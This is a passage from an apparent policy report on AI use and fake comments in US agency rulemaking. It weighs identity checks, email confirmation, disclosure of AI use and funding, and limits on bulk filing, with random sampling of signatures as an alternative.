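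Corcoran (2023) tests AI reading against four purposes of notice and comment: accuracy, accountability in court, democratic legitimacy and "the right to be taken seriously". Software may improve accuracy by finding points that tired staff would miss. Corcoran compares AI reading to cost-benefit analysis, which can also improve decisions while making the process less democratic. The right to be taken seriously is the hardest purpose for software to serve. Someone who describes losing a home to a flood may feel unheard if a program files the letter under "property damage", even if the label is correct.

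Outsiders can seldom tell when an agency has used AI. The law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies do not acknowledge using it in specific rulemakings, so people who might sue over it lack the information they need (abstract in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Dooling is writing about AI-drafted rules, but a commenter whose letter a model misread would face the same problem. An agency could largely solve it by publishing the tool's name, its instructions and the label it gave each comment.

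### Identity checks, disclosure and limits on bulk filing

As ACUS noted, checking that a commenter is human is different from verifying who the commenter is. Requiring proof of identity, such as a government login, would stop most false attribution. It would also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a plant worker who reports that his employer evades a safety rule, or an undocumented immigrant who objects to the Census Bureau's plan.

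An agency that required commenters to verify their identity could face a constitutional challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, but in *Doe v. Reed* (2010) it held that states may generally publish the names of people who sign referendum petitions. A comment on a rule resembles both a leaflet and a petition signature. The requirement might survive, but the agency would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

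The more practical objection to requiring a login is that it reduces access. Suppose a docket would receive 9,500 real comments and 500 false ones, and a login stops all the false ones but also puts off a tenth of the real commenters. The agency then loses 950 real commenters, probably including more of those who already find commenting difficult. In 2021, Free Press made the related argument about ACUS's draft that mass participation matters especially to communities of colour and that agencies should not treat it as a disruption.

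Email confirmation would burden commenters less. The agency would send a link to the address on each comment and mark the comment as confirmed once someone clicked it. Many of the people whose details LCX copied from a data breach would have received such a message and learned of the fraud while the docket was open. A contractor could supply its own mailboxes instead, but thousands of new addresses at a few domains would be easy to notice. People could still use a pen name, and the agency could still read unconfirmed comments for their arguments while leaving them out of any count.

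Requiring people to disclose AI use would probably achieve little. Dishonest commenters would not tick the box, so the agency would mostly identify the people it had least reason to worry about. If officials then took the disclosed comments less seriously, they would be penalizing people for honesty. Officials also couldn't tell from a ticked box whether someone had used AI to correct a comma or to write the whole comment.

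Agencies could ask more useful questions than whether AI wrote a comment, such as whether an organisation supplied the text, who paid for the campaign, and whether the sender has read the comment and checked its citations. In the South Coast case, nobody has established who funded the emails, and knowing this would have helped the board more than knowing which sentences a model wrote. Agencies could require the organiser, rather than each member of the public, to disclose funding, which would also make the requirement easier to enforce. Small volunteer groups would need an exemption.

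Limits on bulk filing are appealing but easy to evade. When CMS's site blocked Weiss's laptop, he switched to other addresses. A strict limit would also block people who share a connection at a library or a union office. Banning bulk uploads altogether could make fraud harder to trace, since reporters found Media Bridge through records of such uploads in the net neutrality docket.

Agencies could instead let registered organisations upload signatures in bulk and check a small random sample. If a fifth of the signatures on a petition were false, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones would all be genuine is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. The agency would have to keep trying until it reached nearly all 20 signatories, to avoid the South Coast district's problem with replies. The check might take one employee a week, and it would work equally well whether a person or a chatbot had written the letters.
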